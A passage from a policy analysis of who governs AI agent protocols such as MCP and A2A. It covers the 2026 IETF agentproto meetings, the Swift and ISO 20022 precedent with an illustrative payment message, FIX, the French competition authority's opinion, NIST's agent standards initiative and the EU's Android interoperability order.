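The IETF therefore scheduled a coordination meeting, catalist, for 18 March 2026 in Shenzhen. Farrel (2026), in *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, wrote that its purpose was to compare the proposals and find out what belonged in the IETF, and explicitly ruled out choosing between them. The planned agenda gave six proposals ten minutes each, followed by half an hour of open discussion.

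One of the six was the work that became agentproto. In *AI Protocols*, their slides for the meeting, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) proposed a protocol for sessions between agents, a way to keep people involved in decisions, and access tokens with tight limits. They planned to ask for a working group in July.

In January, Raggett (2026), of W3C, reported that the planned IETF group would also write a protocol for collaboration between agents, and that it expected to use A2A as the baseline. By July, the draft charter had dropped that protocol and placed MCP and A2A outside the group's scope, as applications that could run on top of whatever the IETF built. So even if the group succeeded, the vendors would still control the text of both protocols.

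### Vienna, 23 July 2026

The nine proponents named in the formal request for agentproto were Rosenberg and eight employees of Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. Of those companies, only Cisco has a seat in the groups that approve changes to MCP and A2A. This supports the case for open participation, since the IETF gave a hearing to large companies that have no vote in those groups. Lacking a vote also gives those companies a commercial reason to prefer the IETF.

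The proponents argued that today's protocols can't handle a conversation that involves several agents and mixes speech, text and large files. In their example, a business traveller's agent has passed the flight and hotel bookings to other agents, and the traveller then asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps through another one, and interrupt whatever that agent is doing without disturbing the flight booking. The proponents wanted a session protocol to keep track of such conversations, and a framework document to explain how it fitted with existing standards for identity, login and transport. A draft from June, *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao and Liu, 2026), claimed more broadly that current agent protocols allow basic messaging but lack the foundations for open use across the internet.

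At the end of the two-hour meeting, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results come from the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from the human note-takers' records.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
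| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on the draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

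Participants favored forming a working group by three to one and rejected its proposed scope by about the same margin. If roughly the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them wanted the group but thought the scope was wrong. These answers are compatible because participants were asked about a charter "based on" the draft, which left room to rewrite it. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, also cautioned against reading "not correct" as "not complete".

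The last two rows are the most worrying for the proponents. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build the protocols, and the chairs added the question about building only during the session. The 42 people who offered to build are a modest number for an organisation that believes in running code, though some of them may work for companies with very large networks.

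None of these polls created a working group. According to the minutes, they were non-binding, and any consensus had to be confirmed on the mailing list. Even so, *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the IETF had chartered the group "with strong consensus".

### Why would MCP and A2A rebuild?

Santosh Pallagatti raised the most practical objection in Vienna. He said that MCP and A2A already manage sessions and context at scale, and asked what would motivate their developers to rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work towards the same goal. In the chair order, this identifier was `ctx-77`, which appeared in every message after the first.

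MCP was also moving in the opposite direction. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that its July release, then five days away, would remove sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026) explains that the change helps companies that spread their traffic over many servers. If no server has to store session data, any of them can answer the next request. Rosenberg replied that a well-designed session protocol could keep this advantage, and that MCP's difficulties with sessions were evidence that developers needed one.

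Ted Hardie, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, suggested instead that the group stop talking about sessions and describe its task as "context propagation", meaning how information about a job should travel with it across several companies, devices and media. He thought this would show the developers of MCP and A2A that nobody meant to replace their protocols.

Suppose the dealer's agent passes the delivery of the 40 chairs to a haulier's agent that doesn't use A2A. The haulier's agent can't interpret the label `ctx-77`. It needs the address, the 15 January deadline and perhaps proof that a real customer placed the order, but it shouldn't learn that the architecture firm was willing to spend 9,000 euros. A standard for context propagation would specify how the dealer's agent shares what the haulier's agent needs and withholds the budget. Brian Trammell suggested that the IETF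 could define what a context identifier means and let A2A adopt the definition, which would be a much smaller job than creating a new session protocol.

Hardie's version addresses the fear of replacement but only partly answers Pallagatti's question about motive. A vendor whose customers mostly use its own agents gains little from making context portable, and may even lose some lock-in. Vendors whose agents regularly work with unfamiliar agents have a better reason to adopt it. Encouragingly, Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that "David (from MCP)", presumably the lead maintainer David Soria Parra, had proposed a change to the charter, though suggesting an edit takes far less work than rebuilding a protocol.

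Other engineers doubted that the work was ready for any standard. Stephen Farrell, a former IETF security director, said that the permissions agents would pass around were very complicated and that nobody had shown how to handle them safely. He suggested waiting until others had built a proof of concept and then filling the gaps. Jennings also worried that some uses of agents may have no reasonably secure solution today, but he saw the IETF's rigour about security as a reason to do the work there. Supporters of the IETF value criticism like Farrell's, which the proponents had to hear before they had a charter and which anyone can now read.

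### Discovery, collaboration and the November meeting

Two related proposals, DAWN and DMSC, cover matters that agentproto leaves out. DAWN deals with how agents and other programs find each other, and so with some of the power a registry's owner would have. According to the IETF (2026) minutes of its 21 July meeting, the security engineer Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group would solve a "really easy" problem and had no plan for anything difficult. The easy part is like looking up a known name in the internet's existing address system, which doesn't help an agent rank rival chair dealers. Forkast, which wrongly reported agentproto's charter, described DAWN's charter as deferred. DMSC concerns secure collaboration among agents of different makers, and had a BoF that could not lead directly to a working group.

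After Vienna, the agentproto chairs were due to reopen the scope on a new mailing list. Drafting continued, and in August the IETF Internet-Draft *Agent Session Requirements* (2026) described itself as a contribution to "the agentproto working group". It could use that wording without any charter because nobody approves the wording of an Internet-Draft.

The November meeting in San Francisco did not clearly settle agentproto's status. The IETF agenda for AUDIT, a proposal about tracing agents' actions, lists agentproto as related work beside four established working groups. This suggests that agentproto may have become a working group too, but only an announcement from the steering group would confirm it. As of early December 2026, the firm public evidence for agentproto is still a set of favourable polls and a rejected scope. An IETF standard for agent communication is neither agreed nor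 close to agreement.

Work on identity is further along because it can build on existing groups. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme in San Francisco. The OAuth group met jointly with WIMSE, which works on how programs prove their identity to one another, to discuss the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. If the architecture firm's purchasing agent starts a helper to compare prices, for example, the dealer may need to know whether the helper has permission to buy, but not who in the firm gave that permission. Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to build trust could also let websites link everything a person's agents do. An open procedure is supposed to bring out such objections early, while the design is still easy to change.

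### W3C and the ITU

W3C's work on agent protocols was at an earlier stage when its AI Agent Protocol Community Group met in November 2025. Anyone can join a community group for free, and the group can publish reports, but only a W3C working group can turn a text into an official web standard. The W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025) shows someone looking for one more supporter to start a separate group on the meaning of agents' messages. In an October overview, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than people might expect.

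The ITU, a United Nations agency, differs from both because its members are governments. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged the IETF to build on the ITU's work instead of redefining identity and meaning itself. The plan for the Shenzhen meeting gave the ITU, W3C, the Linux Foundation and the mobile-phone standards group 3GPP a total of ten minutes. A regulator that wants a formal vote on a technical standard could get one more easily at the ITU than at the IETF, where its staff could speak only as individuals. But ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, so the companies behind MCP and A2A could ignore them, as most of the computer industry eventually ignored OSI.

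## The case for the financial model, a shared utility under public supervision

When the architecture firm pays for its 40 chairs, its bank sends a message in which the amount, the currency and the payer each have a fixed place and meaning. The dealer's bank may compete with the firm's bank, but its computers can act on the message without anyone reading it. Many such messages travel through Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative that financial institutions own and central banks oversee. No other industry has as much experience with competitors exchanging binding messages.

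The best argument for copying this model is that an agent that accepts a price may bind its owner as firmly as a payment instruction binds a bank. Yet A2A defines neither an offer nor an acceptance, and no public authority oversees the committee that votes on its text. Banks agreed on what their messages meant, owned the network jointly so that none could use it against the others, and later accepted a public overseer. Agent developers could do the same for messages that commit someone to a purchase or a payment. Despite this strong precedent, the idea appears to have hardly any declared supporters, and no major AI company, bank or public authority appears to have proposed an equivalent of Swift for agents.

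### Citibank's format and the other banks' answer

Before Swift, banks sent payment instructions abroad by telex, a network of teleprinters. *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012) reports that a single cross-border payment often took more than ten messages. The instructions were free text, so someone at the receiving bank had to interpret them and add the account numbers before typists filled in the forms.

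Citibank's technology centre in New York developed a computer-readable format called Machine Readable Telegraphic Input, or MARTI. Citibank sold it to other banks by subscription from 1971 to 1973, according to the payroll company ADP, but some found it too expensive and others didn't want to move their New York funds to banks that subscribed. The banks also objected to a competitor imposing its own standard on international payments, and rival formats appeared. A former Citigroup vice-president who also served on Swift's board told Scott and Zachariadis that MARTI's aim was correct but that "it had to be a community issue".

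Other banks were already working on an alternative. Sixty-eight banks in 11 countries were sponsoring two feasibility studies by 1971, one on technology and finance and the other on law and organisation. On 3 May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded Swift. They put its headquarters in Brussels, which spared them from choosing between New York and London. The network opened in 1977 and carried more than 120,000 messages a day by February 1979.

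Two things made Swift easier to launch. Its designers kept its messages close to the telex format, so a bank could prepare a message once and send it over Swift or telex, whichever the recipient used. The system also needed few participants to be useful. The former Citigroup executive estimated that the 20 largest international banks did 60% of their messaging with each other.

The common format did not settle who should pay when a message went wrong. After disputes over interest lost through late payments, Swift's members adopted rules in February 1979 on the applicable law, the standard of care, the amount a bank could recover and the timing of payments. A2A has no equivalent rules, so if the dealer's confirmation arrives late and the architecture firm has already bought chairs elsewhere, the protocol does not specify who bears the loss.

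### Owners who are also customers

Swift allocates shares to its members according to how much each pays for its network services, and reallocates them as usage changes. The shares held in each country then determine how many directors it can propose. Under the rules Swift describes for its 25-member board, the six countries with the most shares propose two directors each and the next ten propose one each. The other countries share up to three seats. Six countries can therefore fill 12 of the 25 seats, one short of a majority.

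This differs from the Agentic AI Foundation, where a company buys a guaranteed board seat for a fixed price. But it would not necessarily spread power more widely, because if votes in an agent utility were allocated by number of messages, the largest vendors would probably still hold most of the votes.

Swift's history also shows how owners can keep others out. Its member banks voted in 1987 to admit securities dealers and exchanges, but they blocked international fund managers until 1992. In the 1990s, large corporations complained that Swift put financial firms' needs ahead of theirs because it controlled both the network and the standards. Swift later gave corporations access, but only through member banks. The architecture firm would be in a similar position in a utility owned by AI vendors, because it would be a member's customer.

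### What the overseers can and cannot compel

Swift carries messages but doesn't hold its customers' money or settle their payments, so central banks don't regulate it as a bank or a payment system. Since the late 1990s, the central banks of the G10, a group of large advanced economies, have overseen it under a special arrangement. The National Bank of Belgium leads this oversight because Swift is a Belgian company.

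For most of that time the overseers relied on what Swift calls "moral suasion". They read board papers, security audits and incident reports, question managers and make recommendations. Their five broad expectations cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. They do not certify or approve Swift, which remains responsible for its own security. Nikolaï Boeckx, the National Bank's head of Swift oversight, explained in Financial Forum in 2024 that the arrangement rested on memoranda of understanding and that the overseers wanted a "legal backstop".

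Belgium passed a law on the supervision of financial messaging providers in April 2025. In *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report*, Vincent Versluys of the National Bank of Belgium attributes the law partly to Swift's growing use of off-the-shelf technology and its expansion into services where it has competitors. The committee text in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) covers providers based in Belgium. The strictest rules apply to any provider that averages at least a billion messages a year over three years, once the National Bank has designated it.

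The National Bank can demand information from such a provider, inspect its offices, copy its documents and interview its staff. If the provider breaks the rules and misses a deadline to comply, the bank can replace its managers, suspend its business or appoint a commissioner who must approve its decisions. Daily penalties can reach €50,000, up to a total of €2.5 million, and a separate fine can reach 10% of annual net turnover. The provider must also publish non-discriminatory conditions for access and give written reasons when it refuses a customer, which the fund managers who waited until 1992 had no right to demand.

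The National Bank can demand information about individuals only to check certain rules on the provider's organisation, or where another law expressly allows it, so the law doesn't give it a general right to read people's payments. Central banks abroad can cooperate with the National Bank, but their agreements with it are non-binding and only the National Bank can impose the Belgian penalties. The law requires Swift to use or accommodate internationally accepted communication standards, which leaves other bodies to write them.

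The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Bank expected to designate Swift during the year, and a designation takes effect at least six months after the bank notifies the company. According to Swift's *Supervisory Board Nominations*, shareholders approved the members of a new supervisory board in June, subject to regulatory approval in October. Binding oversight arrived more than half a century after banks founded Swift, so Swift is a poor precedent for supervising a new network from the start.

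Governments have also used other laws to act through Swift. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained payment data from it by subpoena, which the public learned only in 2006. EU sanctions required it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022. A regulator may find a central network useful for these reasons, but companies in countries that fear sanctions would have good cause to stay off a similar network for agents.

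### ISO 20022, a dictionary of business meanings

Swift's original messages had numbered fields, but some of those fields held several lines of free text. ISO 20022, first published in 2004, is a method for building more structured financial messages from a shared dictionary. The dictionary defines a "debtor", for example, as the party that owes money, and the word has this meaning in every message that uses it. The messages can travel over any network, and several national payment systems send them on networks other than Swift's.

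Suppose a group of banks wanted a new message for telling a dealer's bank how much a purchasing agent could spend. The banks would first write a business case. A Registration Management Group, made up of nominees from national standards bodies and international organisations, would decide whether the message was needed and assign it to a committee of payments specialists. The banks would then build the message, using existing dictionary entries where possible. A registration authority would check it against the standard's technical rules and generate the computer-readable format. Once the specialists had approved the result, the authority would publish it for anyone to use.

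Swift is that registration authority. It maintains the dictionary, though it doesn't decide alone which messages are needed, and it also runs the largest network for cross-border payment messages. In terms of the six powers over a protocol, Swift has both influence over the text and control of a service that most international banks can't avoid.

Swift was slow to replace its older message format, MT, with ISO 20022. The National Bank of Belgium's *FMI Report 2023* (2023) lists the move among the major changes the bank was following. Swift had planned to start moving cross-border payments in November 2021 but postponed this until March 2023. Banks could then use either format for payment instructions until 22 November 2025, 21 years after ISO published the standard. After that date, Swift still converted instructions for banks that sent them in the old format.

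A further rule, due in November 2026, was meant to end addresses written entirely as free text. According to a headline in IT Brief's *SWIFT stories*, nearly half of banks risked missing that month's ISO 20022 requirements despite heavy spending.

### The payment for the chairs, field by field

This is part of an ISO 20022 message that the architecture firm's bank could use to pay the dealer's bank. The companies are fictional, and ellipses replace account numbers and other codes.

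```xml
<CdtTrfTxInf>
  <PmtId>
    <EndToEndId>task-481</EndToEndId>
    <UETR>...</UETR>
  </PmtId>
  <IntrBkSttlmAmt Ccy="EUR">8400.00</IntrBkSttlmAmt>
  <IntrBkSttlmDt>2027-01-05</IntrBkSttlmDt>
  <ChrgBr>SHAR</ChrgBr>
  <Dbtr>
    <Nm>Linden Architects</Nm>
    <PstlAdr><TwnNm>Lyon</TwnNm><Ctry>FR</Ctry></PstlAdr>
  </Dbtr>
  <DbtrAcct>...</DbtrAcct>
  <DbtrAgt>...</DbtrAgt>
  <CdtrAgt>...</CdtrAgt>
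  <Cdtr>
    <Nm>Alder Seating</Nm>
    <PstlAdr><TwnNm>Turin</TwnNm><Ctry>IT</Ctry></PstlAdr>
  </Cdtr>
  <CdtrAcct>...</CdtrAcct>
  <Purp><Cd>GDDS</Cd></Purp>
  <RmtInf><Strd>
    <RfrdDocInf>
      <Tp><CdOrPrtry><Cd>CINV</Cd></CdOrPrtry></Tp>
      <Nb>2207</Nb>
    </RfrdDocInf>
    <RfrdDocAmt>
      <TaxAmt><Amt Ccy="EUR">1400.00</Amt></TaxAmt>
    </RfrdDocAmt>
  </Strd></RmtInf>
</CdtTrfTxInf>
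```

| Field | Fixed meaning |
|---|---|
| `EndToEndId` | The payer's reference, which stays the same all the way to the payee. Here the firm has used its A2A task number. |
| `UETR` | A unique code for tracing this payment through every bank in the chain |
| `IntrBkSttlmAmt` | The amount and currency that one bank transfers to the other |
| `IntrBkSttlmDt` | The date on which the money passes between the banks |
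| `ChrgBr` | Who pays the banks' fees. `SHAR` means that each side pays its own bank. |
| `Dbtr`, `Cdtr` | The party that owes the money and the party that receives it |
| `DbtrAcct`, `CdtrAcct` | Their accounts |
| `DbtrAgt`, `CdtrAgt` | Their banks, which ISO 20022 confusingly calls "agents" |
| `Purp` | The reason for the payment. `GDDS` means the purchase or sale of goods. |
| `RfrdDocInf` | The document being paid, here commercial invoice (`CINV`) number 2207 |
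| `TaxAmt` | The amount of tax on that invoice |

When the purchasing agent wrote "We accept 8,400 euros" in its message to the other agent, nobody could tell whether this included tax. The financial format has a separate field for tax. An inspector with access to the records of a thousand banks could find every payment above €5,000 from France to Italy for goods with a single search. To do the same with the A2A records of a thousand dealers, the inspector would have to find out that one dealer writes `total`, another writes `price` and a third puts the figure in a sentence. An AI model could help, but the parties could dispute its interpretation.

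The separate country field also prevents mistakes. Software that searches free-text addresses for the names of sanctioned countries may stop a payment to a shop on Cuba Street in Wellington, New Zealand. If the `Ctry` field is set to `NZ`, the software can check the country code alone.

An entry with a fixed meaning can still be false, since the firm could enter `GDDS` for a bribe. The message also doesn't show which employee approved the purchase, or that the purchasing agent had a limit of €9,000. ISO 20022 has an optional field for a party that starts a payment on the payer's behalf, but the field can identify that party only as an organisation or a private person, not as software. The invoice and tax fields are also optional, so an inspector gets these benefits only if the community that uses the message agrees to fill in those fields.

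### FIX and shared meanings without a shared network

In share trading, by contrast, the fund manager Fidelity and the investment bank Salomon Brothers began work in 1992 on a format for sending each other orders by computer instead of by telephone. It became the Financial Information eXchange protocol, or FIX, which much of the securities industry now uses. Its users run it through a non-profit association, the FIX Trading Community, whose members include fund managers, banks, exchanges and software companies.

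FIX gives each field a number. In an order for shares, `54=1` means "buy", `38=40` sets the quantity at 40, `40=2` means the order has a price limit, and `44=210` sets that limit at 210. Two companies can also agree on their own extra fields, much as they can with an A2A extension.

The FIX association doesn't carry trading orders. Companies connect directly or through a service provider of their choice, so there is no equivalent of Swift for a central bank to inspect. A financial regulator can instead get trading records from the licensed companies at either end, which are legally required to keep them.

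FIX is therefore the closer precedent for A2A, which also began with companies that needed to connect their own systems and now belongs to a non-profit that carries no messages. FIX shows that competitors can agree on exactly what "buy" means without building a common network. It also weakens the case for the full Swift model, because much of what an inspector learns from the chair payment comes from the dictionary, whichever network carries the message.

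### Where the comparison breaks down

The banks that founded Swift were licensed, and many already dealt with each other, whereas anyone with a web server can publish an Agent Card. Membership in a utility for agents would prove little if almost everyone were admitted, but checking applicants would give the utility the kind of power over small developers that Swift's banks used against fund managers. The Belgian rule on open access could limit abuse, but someone would still have to decide what a business such as a furniture dealer must prove before its agent can make sales.

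Payments are also a narrow subject. A standard for securities messages based on Swift's format had about 50 message types, but agents may discuss anything from a broken chair to a merger, and nobody could define all of that in advance. A more realistic version would fix the meaning of only a few messages that create obligations, such as an offer, an acceptance, a spending limit and a cancellation, and leave the rest of the conversation free. These definitions could go in A2A's existing extensions.

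The banks also had a stronger motive to cooperate, because Citibank wanted to charge its competitors for a format it controlled. Anthropic and Google released MCP and A2A under open licences, so their competitors have less reason to pay for a jointly owned replacement. That could change if one company owned the directory in which agents look for each other. A jointly owned directory would resemble Swift's list of bank addresses and would be much cheaper than a network that carried every message.

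Public supervision is the hardest part to transfer. Belgium can fine Swift because Swift is a Belgian company that provides a service. The Linux Foundation publishes the A2A specification, but messages travel directly between the companies that use it, so there is no central messaging provider to supervise under a law modelled on Belgium's. Governments would have to supervise the vendors or hosting companies instead, or persuade everyone to send their messages through a new intermediary. An intermediary would let inspectors look in one place, but an outage, an intrusion or a political order there could stop everyone's agents.

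### What financial companies have done about agents

Swift chose "Digital finance for AI-driven economies" as the theme of its 2026 annual conference (Swift, 2026). However, neither Swift nor the FIX Trading Community nor ISO's financial services committee appears to have published a message standard for AI agents in 2025 or 2026.

Banks and payment companies have been more active, mainly on whether an agent may pay. In August, about two dozen companies, including Visa, Mastercard and the stablecoin company Rain, began working together to standardise authorisation and risk management for purchases by agents (Adams 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). In September, the Singapore-based payments company Ant International began working with Visa and Mastercard on common rules for verifying agents. The aim is for an agent approved in one network to be able to pay in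 all of them (Colliander 2026, *Betaljättarnas drag*).

Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for agentic commerce later that month and called for standards. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment and financial technology companies were already going ahead without them. The banks of 1971 also faced a competitor that had moved first, and they responded by paying for a feasibility study of a network they would own together, a much bigger commitment than a call for standards.

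## The case for public authorities steering or mandating common protocols

The architecture firm is in Lyon and the furniture dealer is in Turin, so French, Italian and EU law already cover the safety of the chairs, the tax on them and the terms of the sale. No public authority has a comparable say over the format of the messages the two agents used to make the deal. Groups of vendors' employees decide that format.

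Supporters of a larger public role argue that protocol decisions affect many people outside the groups that make them. Whoever edits a protocol helps decide whether a message records who approved a purchase, whether agents can find a small dealer, and whether customers can switch to a rival's agent without starting again. Most of the harm from a bad decision falls on people other than the vendors, who may even profit from it, since customers who can't easily leave will keep paying. Foundations and standards bodies can write better rules, but companies can ignore them. A public authority can compel unwilling companies to comply, and supporters think it should do so before lock-in makes change too expensive.

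In 2026 the US government set out to bring engineers together, the French competition authority published recommendations, and the European Commission ordered Google to open parts of its Android phone system. None of these steps required agents to use a particular format for messages to each other.

### The French opinion

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents on its own initiative in January 2026 and received about 40 contributions. It set out its conclusions in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on how competition works in the sector.

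OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower that the authority cites. The authority counts assistants that only answer questions as AI agents, so the figure probably reflects mainly the popularity of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It doesn't measure shares of the messages that agents send each other. But each company also launched at least one of the main protocols, so the companies with the most users also strongly influence the formats.

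The authority regards shared protocols as necessary. Most web pages are written for people, and Mirakl, which sells a remedy for this, estimates that agents can reliably recommend a product from fewer than 1% of product pages. A common protocol would also let a small shop sell through several agents without depending on a single platform. The French state itself uses a shared protocol, MCP, and any agent can search public datasets through the MCP server on its open-data website.

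Two open-source shopping protocols in the opinion show how much a dealer's access can depend on details outside the licence. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with partners including Shopify, Carrefour and Visa. A dealer that uses it publishes a file on its own website listing its services and payment methods. The furniture dealer could do this without applying for admission, though no agent would have to recommend its chairs. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, a dealer has to apply to join a programme and then send in its catalogue through regular data feeds.

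One of the authority's two main worries about common standards is that a single company could end up governing them. Most contributors to the inquiry feared that a dominant company, or a small group including dominant companies, would capture a protocol and impose its terms on the rest of the economy. Some online retailers predicted that whoever controlled the standard would control the sector, because it could set excessive conditions for shops and payment firms. The concern about small groups is relevant to MCP and A2A, since a small group of companies governs both. In discussing these risks, however, the authority doesn't accuse any particular company or foundation of capture.

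Barriers to interoperability could also fragment the internet. Even when a protocol is formally open, the company behind a popular agent can stop documenting or updating the agent's connections. Shops would then have to meet that company's demands or lose a way to reach customers. If several vendors did this, some websites would work only with certain agents.

### What the authority recommends

Three of the opinion's six recommendations bear directly on protocols:

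- **Recommendation 1** asks public authorities to apply the existing rules fully. If an innovation calls for something more, the authority prefers to start with soft law, such as guidelines, or with structured talks between regulators and companies. Any new legislation should preferably come from the EU.
- **Recommendation 5** invites companies to make their services work with other companies' agents, for example through complete and current documentation. Users should also be able to move to another agent without losing much information or functionality.
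- **Recommendation 6** calls for transparent, open and collaborative procedures for writing and maintaining the standards for shopping by agents, so that no dominant company has control or excessive influence. The standards should be as open as security and reliability allow.

The authority's recommendations are advisory. Its opinion doesn't rule on anyone's conduct, and ignoring the recommendations breaks no law. The English summary, the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, addresses the call for open standards to the companies themselves. The opinion therefore supports public steering much more than a public mandate, and it leaves the vendors' engineers in charge of writing the standards.

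Recommendation 6 would still be a useful test if someone applied it. MCP and A2A would do well on open code, and on transparency because their developers discuss changes in public. MCP would do worse on "excessive influence", since two Anthropic employees can veto any change. The authority doesn't specify how much influence is excessive or who should measure it.

### Washington as convener

On 17 February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards and guidance but doesn't regulate the AI industry. NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that without interoperability and confidence in agents, developers might face "a fragmented ecosystem and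 stunted adoption".

The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes as follows:

1. **Standards led by industry.** NIST hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works with other agencies to keep the United States in a leading position at international standards bodies.
2. **Protocols led by their communities.** NIST looks for barriers to interoperable agent protocols and tries to reduce them. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, invests in the development and security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
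3. **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other, and develops security tests.

The initiative's first two publications were non-binding and asked for information. NIST took answers to a list of questions about agent security until 9 March, and comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April. It planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what was stopping particular industries from adopting AI, and promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead". The concept paper is more relevant to the chair purchase, because the dealer needs to know whose agent is calling and what it may spend.

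A public agency that only convenes vendors can still influence a protocol. Suppose NIST concluded that every purchase message should carry the buyer's spending limit and the name of the person who set it. It could publish this as a guideline, the National Science Foundation could pay for the code, and federal agencies could ask for the feature when they bought agents. But A2A's steering committee could vote against including it, and the government's purchasing power wouldn't guarantee its adoption, as the failed federal attempt to promote OSI over TCP/IP showed.

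### How the Digital Markets Act forces a company to open up

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes legally binding duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission had designated seven companies as gatekeepers by April 2026: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The duties apply to 23 of their services, such as Android and WhatsApp.

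Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free and effective access to the features that its own products use. This leaves plenty of room for argument over what counts as effective, so the Commission can use a specification procedure to spell out what a company has to do. The case about AI assistants on Android went through these steps:

1. The Commission opened the procedure on 27 January 2026. It then had six months to reach a decision, as the European Commission (2026) explained in its public consultation.
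2. It sent Google its preliminary findings and published draft measures on 27 April. Anyone could comment until 13 May.
3. It adopted the final, binding measures on 16 July.
4. Google must now build the connections and report on its progress, with most of the work due by 1 August 2027.

The procedure clarifies a duty without deciding whether the company has broken it. It therefore doesn't lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). But if a company fails to carry out the measures, the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

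About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and many of the functions that a capable assistant needs have been almost exclusively available to Google's Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals:

| Purpose | Android features | Example for a rival assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Holding down the home button; a spoken wake word | It responds to its own name while the screen is off. |
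| Understanding the situation | App data stored on the phone; context-aware suggestions; live data from the microphone, camera and screen | It finds a flight number in an email when someone asks about it in a chat. |
| Taking action | Tasks inside apps; automatic control of the screen; system settings | It orders groceries in a background window. |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's AI models on the phone; the rival's own models on the phone; running in the background | It summarises a text without an internet connection. |

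Google can't charge for this access and must also provide it on other manufacturers' Android phones. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from a Brussels think tank, described the April draft as "substantive and well-targeted".

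The final version gave Google more discretion. For five sensitive features, including screen control and tasks inside apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet certain privacy and security conditions. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and applicants must get an answer within four weeks. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that Google runs the scheme that certifies its competitors. Google approves any outside certifier, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. The analysis also finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from interoperability.

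Alphabet challenged the decision at the EU's General Court on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Google cited privacy concerns about this order and a separate one on sharing search data. An EU decision stays in force during such a challenge unless the court suspends it.

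### What the Android order leaves alone

From August 2027, an architect in Lyon should be able to ask a non-Google assistant on an Android phone to open the firm's purchasing app and approve the 8,400 euros. The order regulates access to a phone's features, so it doesn't affect the next step, when the purchasing agent sends its acceptance to Turin. It also doesn't determine who edits A2A or what an A2A message must contain.

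The DMA also covers only one of the three companies in the French figure of 84%. Google's parent is one of the seven gatekeepers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Having many users isn't enough to make them gatekeepers, because the DMA covers only certain kinds of service. The law and economics research centre ICLE notes that a provider can't become a gatekeeper through its AI services unless they fit an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025) had already examined the categories that might apply to agents.

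The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the Commission will assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. The Commission found no need to revise the law for now, but it will consider targeted changes if AI services create new competition problems. Designating a service as a virtual assistant would create duties for the company that provides it, but it wouldn't give the Commission control over MCP, which would still belong to the foundation.

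Article 7 of the DMA comes closer to a rule for messages between agents. It requires WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with rival services that request it, and BirdyChat was one of the first to connect to WhatsApp. A similar duty for agents could require a large vendor's purchasing agent to interact with any dealer's agent that met basic security conditions. But under Article 7 the gatekeeper publishes the technical terms for connecting, and the law doesn't prescribe a neutral format, so a duty to interoperate can turn the largest company's format into the one everybody uses. The Commission decided this year that it was too early to extend Article 7 even to social networks.

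### Making a format compulsory

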